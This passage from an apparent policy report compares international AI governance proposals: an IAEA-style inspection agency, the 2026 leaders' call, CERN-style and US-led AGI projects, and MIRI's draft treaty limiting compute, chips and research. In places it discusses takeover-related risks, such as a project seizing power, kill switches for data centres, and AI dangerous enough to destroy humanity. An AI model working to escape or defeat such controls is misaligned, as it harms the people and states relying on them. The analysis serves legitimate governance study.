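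As an incentive other than chips, Ho and colleagues suggest offering states that accept the rules membership of their Frontier AI Collaborative. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", which combines regulation at home and restrictions on outsiders with a commitment to share AI's benefits broadly. Governments that put training and infrastructure ahead of safety in the UN consultation would presumably prefer such offers to an inspectorate alone.

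Belfield acknowledges three drawbacks. The restrictions give states a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. They divide the world into countries that decide who gets the technology and countries that must qualify for it, a complaint critics have long made about the NPT. They may also antagonise China. He answers that US export controls already have these effects and, unlike his agreement, gave China no way to regain access by proving that it followed the rules.

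That is a fair answer on smuggling and resentment, but the bargain would do least to restrain the United States and China, the two countries in the race. Taiwan and the Netherlands seem very unlikely to cut off the United States over a failed inspection. China would gain something by joining, but the gain shrinks as its own chips improve, and Belfield's estimate that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or decades away dates from 2024. If China exported advanced chips, it could also supply countries that had failed inspection. The bargain is better suited to stopping a third country from becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a place where developers go to escape the rules.

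### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear precedent supports these proposals best on inputs, because both enriched uranium and frontier AI require scarce equipment and large, visible plants. By Belfield's figures, each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If past growth continued, the largest training run of 2030 would be difficult to hide, because by his calculation it could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

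Nuclear inspectors measure the material at a site and compare it with the records to look for a shortfall. This method would not detect the copying of a finished AI model, because the original stays in place. Belfield argues that the agency should instead watch the training run, which resembles enrichment, rather than try to track the software afterwards. This works for models that nobody has built yet, but it does not help with models that are stolen or that developers publish for anyone to download. Rules on security and release would have to cover those. In 2024 Belfield reported that no company had security good enough to be likely to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

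Private companies also play a much larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear technology, and they have trade secrets to protect. In the 1990s, US drug companies lobbied against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention for the same reason, and the treaty still has none. Proponents of an AI agency would limit inspections to the largest data centres, which would affect perhaps five to ten companies, and to hardware checks that do not expose the model. Certification avoids the problem by keeping foreign inspectors out, but it relies on each national regulator's honesty.

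AI also changes faster than the rules could. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, another developer could match the Canadian model two years later with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold, and would not have to notify anyone. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. This would keep the agency's workload small, but the rules would gradually stop covering models as dangerous as today's. He concedes that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

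The hardest difference to overcome is that there is no agreed measure of danger for AI. The IAEA plans its inspections around fixed quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount a first bomb might require. AI regulators use computing power as a stand-in because they often cannot tell what a model can do until it has been trained. Belfield accepts that scientists disagree about the risks of future systems and expects testing to narrow the disagreement. Testing may do so for specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but it is less likely to settle how probable a loss of control is. Governments would have to agree on that risk before they accepted the most intrusive inspections.

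Critics also object that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that, according to most assessments, it has been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. But membership tends to overstate success. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because the comparison supplies concepts, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does not support any particular proposal to copy the IAEA.

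The nuclear precedent is more political than technical. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one of the works under review, it believed the plan would cement American dominance. By the same account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) succeeded two decades later because each superpower could by then destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If the parallel holds, an agreement that locks in one country's lead in AI will fail, and a workable one may have to wait until the United States and China both feel vulnerable.

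### The leaders' call of September 2026

Heads of government backed the idea of an inspection agency on 21 September 2026, when Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders signed at first, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

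The declaration makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

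Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The declaration commits its signatories to much less. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, founds no agency and does not specify the thresholds. It also contains no penalties. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, so if a threshold is based on abilities, states might meet to discuss a system that already exists.

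The request for testing before deployment also fits poorly with the incidents that prompted the declaration. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the other recent breaches also happened before the systems reached customers, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. The rules would have to cover how companies secure their tests, and perhaps require notice before training, as Belfield proposes.

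Neither the United States nor China signed, and Britain and France were absent at the launch. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion piece in India's Tribune, lists India, Japan and South Korea as also absent. It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms between themselves. Of the five places that dominate the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories. The group therefore cannot offer chips in return for safeguards, and it has no right to inspect the data centres that matter most.

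Signatories including the EU, Canada and Australia could make access to their markets depend on outside testing, which is the incentive in Trager and colleagues' proposal. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar argument in November, saying that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Paris Call has been signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

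The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch thinks governments should start with the laws they already have. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, quoted in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, warned that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. He said the EU and the US government could restrain the leading developers now by enforcing European legislation and laws against hacking, with prison terms or fines in the billions. This would be quicker than any of the three designs, and governments could still negotiate a treaty, but it would do little to reassure the US or China about the other.

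Progress since September has been modest. Norway agreed with Britain on 12 November to share methods for testing advanced AI, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Nobody has made access to those chips conditional on safeguards, though a future agreement could. Guterres leaves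 office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The General Assembly will discuss responsible AI at an informal meeting on 15 December. Biometric Update reports that states have not yet agreed on who would have the power to enforce any rules.

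## Joint projects and alliances to build advanced AI

In a joint project, several governments would fund or control AI development themselves, rather than supervise companies through certification and inspection. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory. Particle accelerators became more expensive with each generation until no university and few countries could afford one alone, so governments shared the cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI and adds that a project with democratically accountable members from every region would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a corporate or national one.

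People have used the name, or something close to it, for four kinds of project that have little in common beyond shared costs:

| Kind of project | What it would build | What other developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Public research centre | Safety methods and scientific tools | Carry on, and lend the centre their models |
| European effort to catch up | Trustworthy general-purpose models | Carry on as competitors |
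| Single world laboratory | All of the most advanced AI | Stop above a set level of computing power |
| Alliance led by one state | AGI, and eventually superintelligence | Join, stop or lose access to chips and trade |

### A research centre for safety

The mildest version would only lend computing power to large research projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also describes a "CERN for AI for Good", which would work on clean energy or medicine, and a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control AI systems.

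The AI Safety Project is one of four institutions that Ho and colleagues proposed. It would study how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse, using frontier models borrowed from their developers. Ho and colleagues expect the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, and they want it to have a broad membership eventually. They don't specify a budget or voting rule. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone, but members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

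The main difficulty is access to the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's consent, so companies have good reason not to hand them to an international team. Ho and colleagues argue that researchers can do much of the work without them. Testing a model for dangerous abilities often requires only the kind of online access that customers have. Studying its inner workings requires the weights, but those of an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Studying an older model would help researchers develop general methods, though it cannot reveal a danger that first appears in the newest one.

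The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems they are trying to make safe. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. Even if that worked, the project would do little about the race between states, and they mark safety research with a "no" for managing geopolitical risk.

### A European laboratory

Many European politicians want a CERN for AI because Europe has fallen behind. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for one, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has drawn up a plan. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would provide most of the money upfront. The laboratory would later earn some income by licensing its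 models and renting out spare computing power.

The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and take part in the most sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and join only the less sensitive work. Each country would have a political representative on the board, and the representative's votes would depend partly on how much the country had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the founders would negotiate the threshold. The board would appoint the director and approve major releases but stay out of daily management. It could also suspend or expel a member that shared technology without permission.

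The laboratory would at first publish its models' weights for anyone to use. If models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to approved companies, and for the most dangerous models it would keep the weights and sell access. Outsiders, including rivals in the United States and China, would therefore benefit most from the least dangerous systems, which they could download.

The European plan's budget of about €10–12 billion a year is large for a research institute but small for a frontier developer. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the richest developer need not win, because the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with relatively modest resources. But Belfield estimated in 2024 that a data centre cluster for the frontier models of about 2028 would cost $10–100 billion, and one for the following generation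 $100 billion to $1 trillion. If he is right, the plan could pay for one competitive cluster, whose chips would last only about four years, but not for its successor.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that only one organisation in the world be allowed to build the most advanced AI. They argue that a system could become dangerous during training, so testing it afterwards may be too late. Staff at a single heavily guarded laboratory could monitor each training run continuously and stop it at the first sign of trouble.

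Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a computing limit, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ operations. Member governments would order cloud companies to refuse larger runs, and would deny advanced chips to countries that did not join or comply. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much computing power to train GPT-4, so the limit would have ruled out systems that companies already knew how to build. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it further as algorithms improved.

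The laboratory's researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knows how to prove a large model safe, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs. The laboratory could easily spend years at the first step, in which case its members would in practice have agreed to a halt.

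The United States and China might found the consortium with a few others, but every country could join. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, which are easy to share. But few members would see the model weights. The laboratory would keep its systems off the internet, divide its scientists into separate teams and bind them to secrecy under threat of prison. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want many countries to join the ban but few to take part in the research. A government that joined would give up its own frontier AI and depend on a laboratory that its scientists might never enter, yet the proposal contains no voting rule or formula for contributions. It also sets aside the question of political feasibility.

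### Projects led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) starts from political feasibility instead. The research organisation's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The author presents the work as unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The paper uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

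The project's founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also important to the supply chain, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Members would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ operations (a thousand times MAGIC's limit) elsewhere without the project's approval.

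Members would own shares in the project:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent.
- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Founders would pay in proportion to their shares. Forethought thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the US would pay more than $500 billion for such a run.

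A country outside the project would be in good standing if it did not train very large models or attack members. In return, it would get access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade with members. This resembles the chips-for-safeguards bargain, except that the reward includes part-ownership of the AI.

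The United States would hold most of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. The other members would have a say in a short list of major decisions, including the choice of company, limits on the AI's goals and values, deployment, the release of weights and changes to the treaty. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping the list short. The United States is more likely to accept a project that it runs from day to day, and the project is less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Forethought also thinks that a veto over a few matters secures most of the benefit of involving several countries. Above all, the other members could stop the project from building an AI loyal to one country or one person.

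Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could begin one on its own, although the project's general safety policy would need a two-thirds majority. The list looks adequate if the main danger is one government misusing a finished system, but less adequate if the main danger arises during training, as Hausenloy and colleagues fear.

The original Intelsat is an encouraging precedent in some respects. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it shows that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Its founders began under temporary agreements, which permanent ones replaced in 1973. But Intelsat soon faced competition from national satellites, then regional ones and finally fibre-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001. An AGI project would have to keep competitors away at least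 until the most dangerous stage of development was over.

Belfield proposes a similar alliance in which the United States would share even less power. His public-private partnership would include the US government, its democratic allies and the leading chip and AI companies. Unlike Forethought, he includes Taiwan. He considers three voting systems: consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted partly by contributions, as at the World Bank. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He would therefore have the United States make the decisions itself after informing or consulting its allies, which could object or leave the partnership.

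Belfield models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that paid more got earlier access and more of the technology. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. The partnership would begin with one frontier model and expand if that went well. Over time, chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or exclusively, to the partnership, so that private developers would have to join it to stay at the frontier. Allies would use the finished models online or through licensed organisations that held the weights.

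Belfield ranks this partnership against a purely American project and private development on seven criteria. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding conflict and preventing misuse. It comes second to the American project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he notes that researchers have reached no consensus.

### Who could block a decision

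Whether allies have real influence depends on easily overlooked details of the voting rule. Suppose Forethought's project has trained a model that the US government wants to deploy. Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands object, while the other four smaller founders agree with the US. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, the four objectors have 7.5 per cent between them.

The main version of the plan requires two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so six of the nine founders must agree. Only five do, and the four objectors therefore block the deployment despite their small shares.

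The draft treaty attached to the plan drops the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, so the result then depends on who owns the 23 per cent that is for sale. The table assumes that the total includes only shares whose owners can vote.

| Who owns the 23 per cent for sale | Shares with votes, out of 100 | US share of votes | Can the US decide alone? |
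|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 52% | No |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |

If countries buy all the available shares, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to approve the deployment. The four founders on its side provide 7.5, so it must find the other 7.2 among the remaining shareholders. The objectors can block it only if they persuade enough of those shareholders to join them.

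If companies buy the shares, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the votes, and all the other countries together cannot block it. It would also start in that position, since the shares go on sale in stages. If the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing also carries no votes, the US share of the votes rises to 78 per cent. An ally negotiating this treaty should therefore care much more about the rule that counts founders than about a slightly larger shareholding.

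Votes would also be of little use if the United States could ignore them. Half of the project's data centres would be on American territory, and the US government could try to seize them after losing a vote. To guard against this, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. It also proposes encrypting each model's weights and splitting them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

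Both ideas need more work. If any founder could use a kill switch alone, New Zealand could shut the project down after losing a vote, which would give it far more power than its shares do. Splitting the weights protects the model in storage, but the project must decrypt the model to run it, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy it then. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

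### Pax Silica, an alliance without a laboratory

Some of the countries in these plans already cooperate on AI through Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 for the narrower task of protecting the supply of chips, critical minerals and energy. India became the tenth signatory in February 2026. The announcement, published in News India Times as *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026), presented the partnership as an answer to "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes".

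On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agreed to share responsibility for sensitive technology that could give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and for the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as the White House did in September.

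The signatories also decided to set up working groups, and the five proposed would cover regulation that favours innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and security and resilience. Officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The declaration creates no joint laboratory, common budget or voting system, and sets no limits on what members' companies may build.

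Pax Silica still matters to the larger proposals because of its members. Five of the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal signed the declaration. Anews reported that Germany and the Netherlands were expected to follow within a week, along with Sweden and the European Commission, which would leave only Canada and New Zealand of the nine outside. A future American government that wanted an allied AGI project would already have most of the partners and some practice in protecting technology with them. But these governments joined to compete and to secure their supplies, and they have not agreed to give up any AI development of their own.

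China's reaction to the declaration on AI supply chains also suggests how it might receive a joint project. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objecting to "forming exclusive groupings". The declaration does not name China, but it came at about the same time as new US limits on China's remote access to chips.

### Would a joint project end the race?

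A project that excludes China could become a stronger competitor. In the two-state race described earlier, an alliance makes one side larger without letting the other see what its rival is doing or giving it a reason to stop. The European laboratory would be designed to be another competitor. Forethought's project would do training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

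Forethought argues that the speed would be worth it because a project with a large lead could pause when development became dangerous and still stay ahead. Even a pause of a few months might help greatly. Belfield adds that an alliance would frighten China less than a secret American project. Several governments and companies would know about each large training run, so the United States would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack. The allies could also share test results with China, or even admit inspectors.

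Belfield's argument is reasonable about surprise attacks, but China would also fear falling permanently behind, and a larger American lead would worsen that fear. He thinks the risk of espionage makes a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought would invite China to buy shares, but China could not block a major decision alone even if it bought all 23 per cent. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over a similar imbalance. Only MAGIC would bring both rivals into one laboratory from the start, which also makes it the hardest to negotiate.

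Forethought also suggests restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to automate AI research. Companies and other states could continue to develop useful systems, such as forecasting tools, so they would have less reason to resist. Forethought is unsure whether developers can separate abilities this way. A model that is good at general programming and scientific reasoning will probably be good at AI research too.

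### Power, theft and delay

A joint project would also require the United States to trust its partners and everyone else to trust the project. Forethought warns that if AI improved fast enough, the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A single project would make it easier for one group to take control, since there would be no rival developer to resist or raise the alarm.

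Defenders reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Belfield counted four or five companies, along with their partners, that could work at the frontier in 2024. He compares going from about four projects to one with the alternatives of corporate or national control. An alliance of democracies would add parliaments, courts and partner governments as checks. Forethought proposes making the arrangement temporary, with a new agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

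Internal safeguards could help as well. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors, contingency plans for an internal seizure of power, and a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. These measures might stop an ambitious director, but they would be weak against a government that could dismiss the auditors. Splitting the model weights and giving several founders a veto would protect better against a government, if those measures can be made to work.

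A central project might protect its models better than companies do. It would also be a more attractive target, and each additional member country would bring more people who could betray it. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield proposes copying the security of government weapons laboratories, with intrusive background checks, travel restrictions and windowless rooms. He admits this would slow research and drive some talented people away.

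The original Intelsat shared all its technical information with members, which would be reckless for AGI. A reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests sharing only some information and requiring every member to protect its own developers. It also points out that member countries would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish it. This advantage depends on members getting enough from the project to feel they don't need their own.

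International projects are also slow. The F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and Belfield expects that an allied project would have to wait for the next generation of chips because buyers would already have ordered the current one. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid the years it usually takes to set up a new treaty organisation by using the Joint Undertaking, an existing EU legal form that can combine public and private money and pay competitive salaries. Forethought would begin with a small group and have a plan ready in case a crisis suddenly changed what governments were willing to accept.

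Delay would hurt the European laboratory most, because its competitors would keep developing AI while its members negotiated. MAGIC would face the same problem until a worldwide ban was in force, after which it could take as long as it needed.

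## Agreements to limit or halt development

The world laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose would work only if everyone else stopped building the most advanced AI. Other proposals would also ban this development, but they leave out the laboratory or postpone it until researchers know how to build such systems safely. These proposals would require the United States and China to stop work their companies are already doing.

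### What to limit, and at what level

Ideally, a treaty would limit what AI systems can do. For example, states might ban any system that can copy itself to other computers unaided or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level of skill. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that such a ban might never need loosening, because it would target the danger directly. But a developer might break the ban by accident, since a model's abilities are often unclear until after training.

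Most draft agreements limit training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, and developers can estimate in advance how much they will use. Limits on chips can support a compute limit by making it harder to secretly gather enough hardware for a large training run, and limits on research can support it by slowing the search for methods that achieve more with the same compute.

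*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that earlier proposals set training compute thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. Existing laws mostly start higher. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10²⁵, and a US executive order under Joe Biden required reports above 10²⁶. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so each figure largely reflects how much risk its author would tolerate. Some proposals have several tiers. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations, and would cap that laboratory at 2.5 × 10²⁵.

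The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit compute, chips and research together and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

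### How to calculate a training run

Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $31 million in 2025. Each chip can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second when it works with 8-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company achieves 50 per cent of this speed. The total is:

chips × speed × utilisation × seconds
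= 1,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × (30 × 86,400)
≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The run is more than twice the size that MIRI's draft allows, and it crosses the limit on the twelfth day. An inspector who doubts the company's utilisation figure can assume 100 per cent instead, which gives an upper bound of 5.1 × 10²⁴ from the number of chips and days alone.

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues cite. The table applies this rate to the limit of 10²⁴ operations and, in its last column, to 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

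| Years since the limit began | Compute that a 10²⁴ run would have needed at the start to achieve as much | Threshold that would be as strict as the original | Unmonitored chips that would be as strict as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

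After three years, a permitted training run would achieve as much as a run 27 times over the limit would have at the start. Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate, but within three years they would have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is almost two years of normal progress, so a discovery of that size could make a threshold badly outdated between yearly reviews.

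### The agreement that MIRI drafted

The November 2025 draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want to halt development well before that point, and before AI can automate AI research.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. Both would have to agree to any Council decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handled the agreement's day-to-day operation. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on amendments, which the Council could adopt alone.

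The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²² operations, which would take 1,000 H100s about 14 hours. Canada reports the run in advance and gives the technical body supervised access to the code and training data. The company may use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector visit the data centre. Both must approve the run in writing before it starts, and Canada cannot overrule a refusal by either.

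People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. The separate limit on further training exists because a developer could otherwise make one of these models much more capable.

Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few individuals. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Chip factories could operate only if the technical body could track their output, and the Council could cap how many AI chips the world made each year.

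The research restrictions are the most unusual part of the draft. They cover research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites, and better AI chips. Some of this research would continue under supervision. Members would have to stop the rest, so nobody in their countries could fund, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations.

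The closest precedent for an American ban on publishing AI methods is a 1946 US law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates the constitutional right to free speech, and the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question and affect far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

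Members would not supply AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. If there were credible evidence that any country, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. They would have to explain each attack publicly, stop once the danger was over and refrain from annexing territory or changing the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

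The same measures would apply to members, including the United States and China. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The main restraint on each would therefore be what the other might do alone, much as it is without a treaty. The agreement would add better information and a shared definition of a violation.

The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, as is standard in arms treaties. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it could still come under attack afterwards. These terms might well deter a small country, but it seems very unlikely that the United States or China would dismantle its data centres under the other's supervision just when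 trust between them had collapsed.

### Two other treaties

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also set a compute limit of 10²⁴ operations, with regulation from 10²¹ upwards, but it would have banned using and possessing models above the limit as well as developing them. GPT-4, already far over the limit, would have become illegal on the day the treaty took effect. MIRI's more lenient treatment of existing models would be much easier for governments to defend to companies and the public.

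Miotti's proposed treaty left enforcement for later. Members would have reported suspected violations to the UN Security Council and negotiated over a new inspection agency. Any two countries could have brought the treaty into force by ratifying it, and a member could have left with six months' notice. The treaty did not limit research into better methods, so members would have needed to lower the threshold at yearly conferences in Geneva. At the rate of progress described above, the first conference would have had to cut the threshold by two-thirds.

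In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would stop only models judged too dangerous. Two of the group work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine each model above it at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the model's development. The rules would ideally cover military projects too, and they would not exempt an international laboratory.

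| | 2023 draft treaty | Conditional treaty, March 2025 | MIRI's draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight starts at** | 10²¹ operations | A level that AI safety institutes choose | 10²² operations |
| **Development must stop** | Above 10²⁴ operations, or at human-level AI | When an institute finds the risk unacceptable | Above 10²⁴ operations |
| **Who can change the threshold** | A new agency, once members create it | AI safety institutes | The technical body, unless the US or China objects |

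The conditional treaty would sacrifice far fewer of AI's benefits than the other two, but it relies on tests that are not good enough. Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests cannot show a model to be safe, and that rewording a test can change the result significantly. They want institutes to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but would require a pause only if an institute decides the risk is unacceptable. This leaves open what happens when an institute is unsure, as it usually would be with current tests. Institutes might also be able to examine only models from their own country, in which case the United States would have to trust Chinese tests of Chinese models.

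### When should a limit end?

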